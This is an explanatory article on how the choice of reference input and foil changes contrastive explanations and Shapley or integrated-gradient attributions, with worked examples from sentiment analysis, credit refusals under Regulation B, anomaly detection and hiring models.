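# Choosing reference points for contrastive explanations when no natural baseline exists

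## What is a contrastive explanation, and what is its reference point?

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?" For a machine-learning model, "this" is usually one output, such as the label "positive" for a film review, a refused loan, or an alarm about a pump's readings. Such models can contain millions of learned numbers, and hardly anyone wants a full account of how those numbers produced a single output. A contrastive explanation is simpler because it only has to identify what made the difference between the output that occurred and some alternative that did not.

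A contrastive explanation needs an alternative outcome to compare with, and usually an alternative input as well. For a refused loan, the obvious alternative is approval. The alternative to a positive review or an odd sensor reading is much less obvious, so whoever builds the explanation has to choose one, and that choice can change the explanation. The idea of contrast comes from the philosophy of explanation. The usual method of calculation comes from game theory and economics, where it divides a shared cost among the people who incurred it.

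### Fact and foil

In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton starts with a famine in India. A peasant blames the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for failing to build up food reserves. Both name real causes of the same event, but Lipton argues that they are answering different questions. The drought explains why there was a famine this year rather than in other years, but the lack of reserves is needed to explain why there was a famine in India rather than in another country that also had a drought.

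The event to be explained is called the fact, and the alternative is called the foil. For a model, the fact is the output it gave, and the foil is another output it might have given. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) took these terms from Lipton and brought them to researchers who build explanation software. People often leave the foil unsaid. Miller's example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "because she was hot" works well if the foil is leaving the door closed, but badly if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is also a reason to do that.

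On Lipton's account, a contrastive explanation must cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. Suppose Smith has paresis, a late consequence of syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's untreated syphilis explains why he rather than Jones has paresis, if Jones did not have untreated syphilis too. David Lewis had proposed a looser test, which requires only a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. Smith's syphilis passes that test even if Jones also has syphilis, because Smith's infection could never have given Jones paresis. But in that case it doesn't explain the difference between the two men. Lipton's test correctly rejects it, and applying that test requires finding out whether Jones had untreated syphilis.

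### Three kinds of contrast

Miller reports three kinds of contrastive question from the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber. Applied to models, they look like this:

- Within one object (P-contrast): why does object *a* have property P rather than property Q? Why is this review positive rather than negative?
- Between objects (O-contrast): why does *a* have P while *b* has Q? Why is this review positive while that one, about the same film, is negative?
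- Within one object over time (T-contrast): why does *a* have P at one time but Q at another? Why does the monitor flag the pump today when it raised no alarm last week?

O-contrasts and T-contrasts both include a second case for comparison. In the T-contrast, that case is the same pump a week earlier. A P-contrast supplies only another label and doesn't specify which text, if any, to compare with the review.

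Even a single number can be contrasted with several reference points. Weber and Van Bouwel (2009), in *Causation, Unification, and the Adequacy of Explanations of Facts*, take the Belgian employment rate for 2006, which was 61% of people aged 15 to 64. One can ask why it was not 64.4%, the European Union average, if that is what one expected; why it was not 70%, the Union's target; or why it was 61% when the Dutch rate was 74.3%. Someone surprised by the figure wants to know which cause they overlooked, while someone who hopes to raise it wants a cause that policy can change. The Dutch figure also shows that the target is achievable.

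Van Bouwel and Weber also allow for questions about a plain fact, with no foil. People ask these out of curiosity, and answering them requires an unbroken causal chain. Most of the writers Miller surveys instead hold that every why-question has a foil, stated or not. The dispute matters little for the numerical methods described below, because they cannot run without a comparison, even if the user had none in mind.

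### An outcome is not yet a case

A foil is an outcome, such as "negative" when the outcome being explained is "positive". Many texts are negative, however, and a method that compares inputs word by word needs a specific one, or a substitute, to compare with the input being explained. This is the reference input, which much of the technical literature calls the baseline.

Lipton gives a reason why the foil alone does not settle the reference point. To explain why Johnson won a race rather than not, one has to imagine how things would have been earlier if he had lost, and he could have lost in many ways. It is easier to reason forwards and say that if Johnson had never trained, he would not have won. Lipton accepts that reasoning backwards is vaguer, but an actual comparison case helps to make it more precise. Jones, who is healthy, serves as a surrogate for Smith as he would have been without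 paresis. The surrogate should be a good match, since Lipton holds (in a passage that Miller quotes) that a sensible contrast needs a fact and a foil with largely similar histories.

Anyone with access to a model can rerun it on an altered input. This comes close to comparing a case with itself, the ideal experiment that Lipton says nobody can perform on people such as Smith, but someone still has to choose how to alter the input.

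The foil and the reference input are separate settings, and either can change while the other stays fixed. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) changes the foil and keeps the reference input fixed. One of its tasks is to guess a person's occupation from a short biography. An affiliation with a medical centre is a good answer to "Why is this person a dentist rather than an accountant?" but a nearly useless answer to "Why is this person a dentist rather than a surgeon?"

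Jacovi and colleagues' method works inside the network. The last layer holds one list of weights for each label, and the network predicts the label whose weights best match its internal representation of the text. They subtract the foil's weights from the fact's weights to get a direction in the representation, and keep only the part of the representation that lies along it. They discard everything at right angles to that direction because it supports the two labels equally. They also had to decide how to remove a word from the text, and chose to replace it with a mask token.

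In another experiment, the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Models trained for this task are known to rely on word overlap, where every content word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. Jacovi and colleagues erased the information about overlap from the representation and measured how much the fact's share of the combined probability of fact and foil fell. With "follows" as the fact, the share fell by 0.433 when the foil was "neutral" and by 0.006 when it was "contradicts". Only the foil differed between the two measurements. So overlap is a large part of why the model answered "follows" rather than "neutral", but almost no part of why it answered "follows" rather than "contradicts".

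### Dividing a difference among features

Two real cases seldom differ in just one respect. Lipton's account does not settle what to do when some of the differences favour the fact and others work against it.

Feature attribution is a numerical way of dealing with this. It is a list of numbers, one for each feature of the input (a word, a pixel, an applicant's income), that divides the difference between two model outputs among the features. Write $f$ for the model's output score, $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ for the input to be explained, $x'$ for the reference input and $\phi_i$ for the number that feature $i$ receives. Most methods of this family aim for the following property:

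$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Completeness means that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the reference. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that this property is also called "summation to delta" and "efficiency". Changing the reference usually changes this difference as well as the individual attributions.

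The foil is set separately, by the choice of $f$. For a model with many labels, $f$ might be the score for "dentist", or the score for "dentist" minus the score for "accountant". This choice is easy to miss in a sentiment model with a single scale from negative to positive, because a higher score for one label is automatically a lower score for the other.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify using a reference input by appealing to the way people assign blame. People blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Most networks, however, do not allow a feature to be removed. An image classifier, for example, needs a value for every pixel. The feature is therefore given a reference value that represents its absence, an idea called missingness. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*,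 state missingness formally as an axiom: if a feature has the same value in the input and in the reference, its attribution is zero.

Ancona and colleagues note that this is ambiguous, because the stand-in has to be a legal input value and a real feature may happen to have that value. If black stands for absence, the black pixels in a photo of a black cat count as absent and receive no attribution, however much the classifier relied on them. Sundararajan and colleagues held that most deep networks have a natural stand-in, a baseline with a neutral prediction, and gave the black image as their example for object recognition. For text they used a vector of zeros, which they acknowledge is not a valid input.

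### The Shapley value with one reference input

Lloyd Shapley devised his value in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the version that uses a single reference input. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features and $S$ any subset of it. Build a mixed input that has the actual values for the features in $S$ and the reference values for all the others, and call the model's score for it $v(S)$:

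$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S})$$

With no features in $S$ this is the score of the reference, and with all of them it is the score of the actual input. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The square bracket holds the change in score when feature $i$ switches from its reference value to its actual value while the features in $S$ have already switched. $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly those features come before $i$ when all the features are switched in a random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average effect of switching a feature over all possible orders. With two features there are two orders, and each gets a weight of one half.

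A sentiment model makes this concrete. Suppose it scores texts from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive), and that it gives these invented scores:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| "not bad" | +0.4 |
| "bad" | −0.8 |
| "not" | −0.1 |
| empty text | 0 |
| "very bad" | −0.9 |
| "not good" | −0.6 |

The fact is that "not bad" comes out positive. Which word is responsible?

Measuring each word's effect by deleting it counts the combined effect of the two words twice. Without "not", the score falls from +0.4 to −0.8, a drop of 1.2. Without "bad", it falls to −0.1, a drop of 0.5. These drops add up to 1.7, but the whole text scores only 0.4 above the empty one.

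The Shapley value avoids this by taking the empty text as the reference, adding the words one at a time, and averaging each word's effect over both orders. If "not" goes in first, it changes the score by −0.1, and "bad" then adds +0.5. If "bad" goes in first, it changes the score by −0.8, and "not" then adds +1.2. The average for "not" is (−0.1 + 1.2)/2 = +0.55, and for "bad" it is (0.5 − 0.8)/2 = −0.15. These sum to +0.4, as completeness requires.

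If the reference is "very bad", the second word is the same in both texts, so "bad" receives 0. The first word changes from "very" to "not" and receives the entire difference, 0.4 − (−0.9) = +1.3. If the reference is "not good", "not" is common to both texts and receives 0, while the change from "good" to "bad" receives 0.4 − (−0.6) = +1.0.

| Reference input | Difference to divide | "not" | "bad" |
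|---|---|---|---|
| empty text | +0.4 | +0.55 | −0.15 |
| "very bad" | +1.3 | +1.3 | 0 |
| "not good" | +1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |

Depending on the reference, the word "bad" counts slightly against the positive score, not at all, or entirely in its favour. All the rows are correct, because each reference goes with a different question. With the empty text, the question is why these two words together score above neutral. With "very bad", the question is why this use of "bad" is not a complaint, and the answer is the negation. With "not good", the question is why this negation is not a complaint, and the answer is that it negates "bad". A reader who received only the last row, without the reference, would learn that "bad" made a review positive and might fairly conclude that the model was broken.

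"Very bad" and "not good" are both negative texts, so either fits the foil in the question "why positive rather than negative?", but using them as reference points leads to opposite answers. The empty text does not fit this foil because its score is neutral.

The row for the empty text depends on the score for "not" alone, and hardly anyone writes "not" as a whole review. This input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike those the model was trained on, so its score may mean little. If the model had given it −0.5 instead of −0.1, "not" would receive +0.35 and "bad" would receive +0.05, flipping the sign for "bad". The other two rows use only phrases that people do write. An input with $n$ features has $2^n$ mixtures, and for longer inputs many of these combine pieces that never occur together.

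One can also average over several reference inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a variant that draws $x'$ at random from a reference distribution, which is a weighted set of reference inputs. Giving "very bad" and "not good" equal weight yields +0.65 for "not" and +0.5 for "bad". This result averages the answers to two different questions, although it looks more balanced than either row of the table. The choice of weights also needs to be justified.

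### Integrated gradients

For neural networks, a common alternative to the Shapley value uses gradients. A gradient is the slope of the output as a feature changes slightly. The slope at the input itself can mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as a single feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. When the feature is 2, the slope is zero, so the feature would seem to have no effect, although the output is 1 there and 0 at the reference.

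Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slope along the straight line from the reference to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the position along the line, from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input, and $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ is the point at that position. The fraction after the integral sign is the slope of the output with respect to feature $i$ at that point. The integral averages these slopes, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the feature's change from reference to input. In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so the average is one half. The feature changes by 2, so the attribution is 1, which is the whole difference in output.

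Integrated gradients satisfies completeness. It also satisfies the missingness axiom, because the factor in front of the integral is zero for a feature that does not change. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the attributions add up to the difference in scores, and to use more points if they do not.

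The reference matters here too. Sarpong and Commey consider the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With the reference (0, 0), each feature gets a score of one half. With the reference (1, 0), the second feature gets the full 1 because it is the only one that changes. The six scores for "not bad" and its variants would not be enough to compute integrated gradients, because the method uses the model's slopes at points between texts. Networks represent words as lists of numbers, and the straight line between two such lists passes through points that don't correspond to any word.

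The two methods can also disagree when they use the same reference. For example, when the output is the smaller of two features, with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to the first feature, because it alone limits the output along the straight line from the reference to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues, who favour integrated gradients on other grounds, call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

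Mathematicians have tried to settle such choices with axioms. A well-known theorem shows that, once $v$ is fixed, the Shapley value is the only way of dividing the total that satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi object that this proves less than people think, because there are many ways to define $v$ for the same model and they give very different results. For integrated gradients, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims of 2017, and they prove four new results that do single the method out within a class of attribution methods. All of these theorems take $x'$ as given and concern only how to divide $f(x) - f(x')$, so they don't help in choosing $x'$.

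## Why does a loan refusal suggest a comparison when a sentiment label or an anomaly alert does not?

*From Feature Importance to Natural Language Explanations Using LLMs with RAG* (2024) states the common view that contrasting cases are less straightforward in sentiment analysis or anomaly detection than in lending. This view is mostly right about the foil but much less so about the reference input, because the official guidance for American lenders accepts two reference inputs, which can lead to different answers.

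### What a loan decision supplies

Five things about lending make the comparison seem obvious:

- There is one foil. The lender could have approved the application instead, and had no third answer to give.
- There is a known pass mark. The model gives each applicant a score, and the lender approves everyone on one side of a cut-off that it chose itself.
- The features have comparable values. Every application contains an income and a credit history, so one can subtract one applicant's values from another's.
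- There are many real cases of the foil, because the lender keeps files on the people it approved.
- Someone wants the foil. Nobody has to guess why the applicant is interested in approval.

Many questions have more than one possible foil. In *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions*, Borg and Bex (2021) study software that reaches conclusions by weighing explicit arguments against each other. They see no single strategy for supplying the foil when a user asks "why A?" without stating one. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether someone qualifies for a loan, the foil is "not A". If the answer comes from a larger set, as a medical diagnosis does, the foil might be any other member of the set. For example, a doctor who reads "pneumonia" may have expected bronchitis or a blood clot in the lung.

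Their own software avoids this problem because, unlike a trained neural network, it records which arguments conflict. In one of their examples, adapted from a system used by the Dutch police, the conclusion is that a webshop is fraudulent. The foils are the recorded arguments that attack this conclusion, for instance that the complaint no longer counts because the customer retracted it.

"Not A" is also a weak foil in general. Miller reports Lipton's argument that answering "why P rather than not-P?" amounts to listing all the causes of P, which is the long answer that a contrast was supposed to avoid. The problem remains for loan decisions, even though "not refused" can only mean "approved", because approved applicants differ from one another. Some have high incomes and short credit histories, while others have modest incomes and long ones.

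### One foil, several reference inputs

American credit law shows this. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give its principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to be factors that the lender actually scored, but it doesn't require the notice to explain how a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough.

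Under the comment, a lender that uses a scoring system may give as its reasons the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of applicants who scored at or slightly above the minimum passing score or of all applicants. The lender may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results to either of these. A large revision of Regulation B in April 2026 did not change this. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists three core changes, none of which concerns the reasons for a refusal.

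Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and approves anyone with 60 or more. More points are always better, so a high score for card use means the person uses little of their credit limit.

| | Income | Credit history | Card use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 20 | 10 | 15 | 45 |
| Average of marginal passers | 28 | 12 | 21 | 61 |
| Average of all applicants | 30 | 30 | 20 | 80 |
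| Shortfall against marginal passers | 8 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| Shortfall against all applicants | 10 | 20 | 5 | 35 |

Compared with marginal passers, the applicant's main problem is income and credit history hardly matters, but compared with all applicants, the main problem is credit history. The rows disagree because people who barely pass in this population tend to have poor credit histories themselves and make up for it elsewhere. The applicant's credit history is therefore close to theirs, although it is far below what most applicants have. The method of dividing the difference does not cause the disagreement. The score is a plain sum, so each factor's Shapley value has the same size as its shortfall in the table, and both rows satisfy completeness.

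In this example, the comparison with marginal passers is no more useful to someone who wants to qualify than the comparison with the average of all applicants. Matching the marginal passers on income and card use would give the applicant 28 + 10 + 21 = 59 points, one short of approval. Raising credit history alone to the average of all applicants would give 20 + 30 + 15 = 65, which is enough, although building up a credit history can take years. Other numbers could reverse this result, since neither comparison is designed to find the easiest route to approval.

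Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, observe that neither official method uses the decision boundary as the point of comparison. They argue that comparing applicants with averages picks out extreme deficiencies instead of near misses that an applicant could readily fix. But they also see value in this, because an applicant may deserve to know what counted most heavily against her even if she can't change it, and advice about only the easiest change might hide that. They also doubt that lenders actually use either method.

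In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) favour an approved reference close to the cut-off. A refusal notice explains why the lender refused rather than approved, one of the two official methods uses marginal passers, and lawmakers meant the notices to teach applicants where they fell short. The first argument, which takes approval as the foil, seems the strongest. An average over all applicants includes people the lender refused, so it is not really a case of approval, even if the average total is well above the pass mark, as it is in the table.

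"Close to the cut-off" still leaves a choice of profile. One option is the passing profile closest to the applicant. In the example, the closest by straight-line distance in points is 25, 15 and 20. The applicant falls short of it by exactly 5 points on every factor, so no factor stands out as the main reason. If distance is instead the total number of points added, every way of adding 15 points is equally close.

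Points make income and credit history comparable in their effect on the score, but not in the effort needed to change them. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender in whose data an extra year in a job is equivalent to $5,000 of income, and a competitor in whose data it is equivalent to $10,000, so the two could give the same person different reasons for a refusal.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo considered several reference points when they designed a method for writing refusal notices. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) say it is common to compare the applicant with someone whose values are at or near the maximum, and suggest that medians or other percentiles would be more reasonable. They also consider the nearest point on the decision boundary, and the nearest point that the applicant could reach by changing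 only some of the factors. They think the nearest point is the most favourable for the applicant, but it differs between applicants, which makes it hard to explain to many customers. The boundary is also only an estimate from data. Their method accepts any of these reference points, and they do not recommend one.

Even "applicants just above the pass mark" leaves open which of those applicants to use, and that choice can change the explanation. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit files and trained a model on them. In each of five runs, they compared 400 refused applicants with passing applicants from a narrow band next to the cut-off, using 50 references for each. They first drew the references at random from the band, then chose the people in it whom the model's decision trees grouped most often with the applicant.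 Changing the selection method changed the leading reason for 32% of the refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, while keeping the references fixed, changed the leading reason for only about 7%.

One applicant in the simulation had a recent, seriously late payment and was using 53% of a card limit. The randomly drawn passers also used 53% on average, and only about half had any late payments. Compared with them, late payments contributed +1.87 to a total gap of 1.76 in log odds, a scale for risk, while card debt contributed −0.07, slightly in the applicant's favour. The similar passers had all paid late at some point, but they used only 27% of their limits. Compared with them, the contribution from late payments fell to +0.61 and the contribution from card debt rose to +1.14, while the total gap hardly changed, at 1.75. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this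 case because the change was so large, and the 32% comes from simulated files, so it is not an estimate for real lending. But everyone in both reference groups had narrowly passed, and either group would seem to fit the official wording.

*Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending* (2018) concluded from an experiment with real loans that credit lending has no obvious reference. Barocas and colleagues point out that lenders also set an interest rate, so there may be more than one foil. A borrower who would accept only a low-interest loan learns little from an explanation of how to qualify for a high-interest one, and may not realise that the explanation is about the high-interest one.

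### What a sentiment label lacks

A sentiment model with only two labels has a clear foil, because "positive" has exactly one alternative, as "refused" does. The foil is less clear when the model also has a neutral label or gives a score on a scale. For example, a model might give the invented review "A superb film, if a little long" a score of +0.6 on a scale from −1 to +1. Someone who asks why the score is not negative is comparing the review with one that contains a word like "dreadful". If the question is why it is not neutral, a better contrast is a sentence that expresses no opinion. Someone who asks why it is not just +0.2 is comparing "superb" with a milder word such as "decent". The answer is "superb" each time, but the word explains the direction of the opinion in the first case, the presence of an opinion in the second, and its strength in the third. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations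 with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the selection of the foil in classification "non-trivial".

A sentiment model also has a cut-off, the score at which its label flips. But a person who crosses the cut-off for a loan gets money, and usually nothing comparable happens to a review when its score crosses zero. The texts near the sentiment boundary also have little in common. They may include both bare plot summaries and reviews that mix high praise with abuse.

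The largest difference is in the features. Every loan application has an income, so "the average income of people who just passed" is meaningful. The third word of a review has no such average, because it may be "superb" in one review and "the" in the next, and the two positions correspond only by accident. A word also has no default value to reset it to. Neither of the official methods for loan refusals works on text in this form, because nobody can say on which word a review fell furthest below average.

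This depends partly on how the model represents text. Simple sentiment models count how often each word in a fixed vocabulary occurs and ignore the order. In such a model, "superb" is a feature that every review has, with the value zero in most of them, so zero is an ordinary value and an average exists. Both methods from Regulation B would then work. But discarding word order also loses much of the meaning of phrases such as "not bad", because the counts don't record which word "not" modifies.

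Negative reviews, which are real cases of the foil, are plentiful. But a negative review of another film will differ from the one in question in nearly every word, and most of those differences have nothing to do with sentiment. Lipton's requirement that fact and foil have largely similar histories is therefore hard to meet by searching an archive. However, anyone can write a close contrasting case by changing a word or two of the original review, and any reader can judge whether the result still makes sense. Realistic credit records are harder to invent. Sudjianto and Burakov had to swap card balance, card limit and the percentage used as one block, because changing only one would have produced a record that no applicant could have.

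Finally, often nobody wants the other outcome. Someone who writes a positive review does not wish the model had called it negative. A hotel manager reading a bad review does want a good one, so the foil is as clear for her as for a loan applicant. But to get one she would have to change the hotel, so an explanation in terms of the review's words helps her only if they refer to something like the breakfast or the noise.

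### What an anomaly alert lacks

Judged by the same five conditions, an anomaly alert is in several respects closer to a loan refusal than to a sentiment label. The alternative to "anomalous" is "normal". For a pump, the detector has a threshold, each sensor gives a number at every moment, and the archive may hold months of ordinary operation. The operator wants the pump to return to normal.

The anomaly detector in *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) scores a data point by how far it lies from the bulk of the data along a set of directions, each a weighted combination of the features. It explains the score by crediting each feature according to the feature's weight and how far the point's value is from the feature's median. This resembles comparing a loan applicant with all applicants.

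Sometimes the reference is clear enough to leave little choice. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) describes an image-based detector that counts the parts of an object and reports the observed number beside the normal one, as in "label: 0 vs. 2". If a product always has two labels and this one has none, the normal count is the obvious reference. Automatic refusals in lending are similar. If a lender turns down every applicant who has declared bankruptcy, the CFPB requires it to disclose that specific factor, and the explanation needs no average for comparison.

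Most anomaly alerts don't suggest a comparison, because "normal" covers many different patterns. Approved borrowers differ too, but their average income is still one that somebody could have. A pump that either idles or runs at full load may never operate at the average of the two. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that using randomly sampled normal periods as the baseline mixes such states and spreads the attribution across several sensors, while using periods that match the sensors that still look normal identifies the faulty sensor more clearly.

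An anomaly detector may also lack information about the fact being explained. A lender's model is trained on people who repaid and people who defaulted, so it contains some information about what separates them. A detector may have been trained without any labelled anomalies. Its alert then means only that the new reading is unlike the training data, and an explanation can list the differences but not show which ones matter. A harmless change in room temperature and the first sign of a worn bearing can both count as departures. The threshold is also less informative, because without examples of failure people have to base it on something else, such as how many false alarms the staff will tolerate.

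The operator also tends to want more than the contrast with normal can give. "Because the pressure is low" may be a correct answer to "why did the alarm go off?", but a mechanic needs to know whether to look for a leak or a blocked filter. *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (2026) tries to meet this need by ranking candidate diagnoses. Its network learns weights for how strongly each sensor influences others, and each diagnosis consists of one or more of these influences. The method scores a diagnosis by the average change in the weights of its influences, assuming that a fault changes the influences along which it spreads more than the rest.

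The yes-or-no question has now become the kind that Borg and Bex illustrate with medicine, where the foil may be any member of a larger set. A normal reading can serve as the reference for explaining why the alarm went off, but it is much less help in explaining why the cause is a leak rather than a blocked filter, because the pressure is abnormally low in either case.

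## How much does the reference point change the explanation?

As the "not bad" example showed, changing the reference point can reverse a word's role in an explanation. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) uses this effect to explain why several popular methods explain the same prediction differently, even though they all compute Shapley values and so are said to satisfy the same axioms.

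### One hire, four explanations

Merrick and Taly's example is a system that recommends applicants to a moving company. Its inputs are whether an applicant is male and whether the applicant lifts well, and it outputs 1 for "hire" and 0 for "no hire". Version A outputs 1 for every man, regardless of lifting ability, while Version B outputs 1 only for men who lift well. In their invented pool of applicants, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, 10% are women who don't, and none are women who do.

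Consider a man who lifts well, for whom both versions output 1. Four methods divide the credit like this:

| Method | A: male | A: lifting | B: male | B: lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| QII | 0.10 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| IME | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

SHAP gives lifting half the credit in version A, even though version A ignores lifting. Those numbers would mislead an auditor looking for sex discrimination. Version B requires both features equally and the applicant has both, but only IME splits the credit evenly.

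These values are exact, so the difference comes from what each method puts in place of a switched-off feature, not from sampling error. SHAP, as originally defined, averages over applicants who share the switched-on features. Every good lifter in this pool is a man, so knowing that someone lifts well is enough to predict that version A will hire him, and SHAP gives lifting credit because it indicates sex.

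KernelSHAP, a common way of computing SHAP values, takes the missing values from a random member of the pool, whether or not that person resembles the applicant. QII draws each missing value separately, so it can produce a woman who lifts well even though the pool contains none. IME treats all possible combinations of values as equally likely.

### An average of single comparisons

The main result of the paper is that KernelSHAP, QII and IME all average over comparisons with single reference inputs. If $D$ is the reference distribution and $\phi_i(x')$ is the Shapley value of feature $i$ with the single reference $x'$, then

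$$\phi_i(D) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\bigl[\phi_i(x')\bigr]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over references drawn from $D$. The result follows from Shapley's linearity axiom, under which, if the amount to divide is an average of several amounts, each share is the average of the corresponding shares.

Version B has only four possible references, so it can be checked by hand. The middle columns of this table give the credit in each comparison, and the last three give the weight each method puts on that comparison.

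| Reference | Male | Lifting | KernelSHAP | QII | IME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, poor lifter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Woman, good lifter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Man, poor lifter | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Man, good lifter | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

For KernelSHAP, being male receives 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05, and lifting receives 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 1 = 0.45, as in the first table. The other two columns are calculated the same way. The three methods give identical answers for any single reference. Lifting receives most of the credit under KernelSHAP because the pool has many men who lift badly and no women who lift well. The same hiring rule would get a different explanation with a different pool of applicants.

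SHAP in its original form does not fit this scheme, because its references change with the features that are switched on. It also lacks the other three methods' guarantee that a feature the model ignores gets zero, whatever the reference distribution. In those methods, such a feature gets zero in every comparison and therefore zero on average.

### Formulate, approximate, explain

Software usually supplies a default reference distribution. Merrick and Taly want the person who receives the explanation to choose it, and they propose a three-step procedure.

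The first step, *formulate*, is to ask a contrastive question that picks out relevant references. They suggest that if grading software gives an essay a B+, it should be compared with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all essays. They tried this on a model that predicts whether Lending Club borrowers will default. The model gave one high-income applicant a risk score of 0.28, above the cut-off they had assumed.

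| References | Average score | Recent accounts | Address | Credit score | Income | Debt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applications | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio seem irrelevant when the application is compared with all applications, but they account for 0.07 of the total when it is compared with accepted ones. Merrick and Taly fairly conclude that the first comparison would mislead, but the change is small. The number of recently opened accounts ranks first and the address second in both comparisons, so a notice giving the two main reasons would be the same. Using a uniform distribution over possible values changed the explanation more, giving 0.07 to the address and only 0.03 to recent accounts.

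The second step, *approximate*, is to draw a sample of references, compute the Shapley values for each and attach a confidence interval to the average. Another model in the paper, which predicts hourly bicycle rentals, predicted 210 for nine o'clock one evening in May. With 100 randomly drawn reference hours, the average attribution to the time of day was −10 rentals, with a 95% interval from −36 to 15, so even the sign was uncertain. With the full test set as references, the average was 3 and the interval ran from 0.0 to 5.1. At the time, KernelSHAP's official software warned users who supplied more than 100 references.

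The width of the first interval implies a standard deviation of about 130 rentals across references. More sampling makes the estimate of the average more precise but does not reduce that spread.

The last step, *explain*, is to summarise the single comparisons, and an average can be badly misleading here. The time of day received the largest attribution of all five features in over 60% of the single comparisons, yet its average attribution was 3 rentals, which suggests that it hardly matters. Merrick and Taly used a clustering algorithm to sort the references into five groups with similar attributions. The evening hour received +140 compared with a group of quiet hours, whose average prediction was 28 rentals, and −247 compared with the busiest group, whose average was 375. Nine in the evening is presumably busier than the small hours and quieter than the rush hour, and the positive and negative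 attributions cancel out when averaged.

Their third model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and it gave one highly educated person a score of only about 0.06. With references drawn from the data set, marital status has the largest attribution, at −0.10. With references drawn uniformly, capital gain gets −0.79 and no other feature gets more than 0.04 in either direction. This person has no capital gain, like over 90% of the people in the data. But a number drawn uniformly from a wide range is almost never zero, so nearly every uniform reference was an imaginary person with investment profits, whom the model scored highly.

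Clustering the real references turned up something more awkward. Two of the groups had the same average score, 0.67, and so left the same difference to explain:

| Group | Share of references | Marital status | Relationship | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10.2% | −0.28 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Second | 2.1% | −0.14 | −0.04 | −0.47 |

Someone who asks why this person did not get a fairly high score could receive either row, and the main reason would be marital status in one and education in the other. The average over the whole data set hides both patterns, partly because 55% of the references resembled this person and had attributions close to zero. Merrick and Taly acknowledge that the number of groups was arbitrary, so the groups help describe the spread but are not evidence of distinct kinds of people.

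### No best baseline for images or tables

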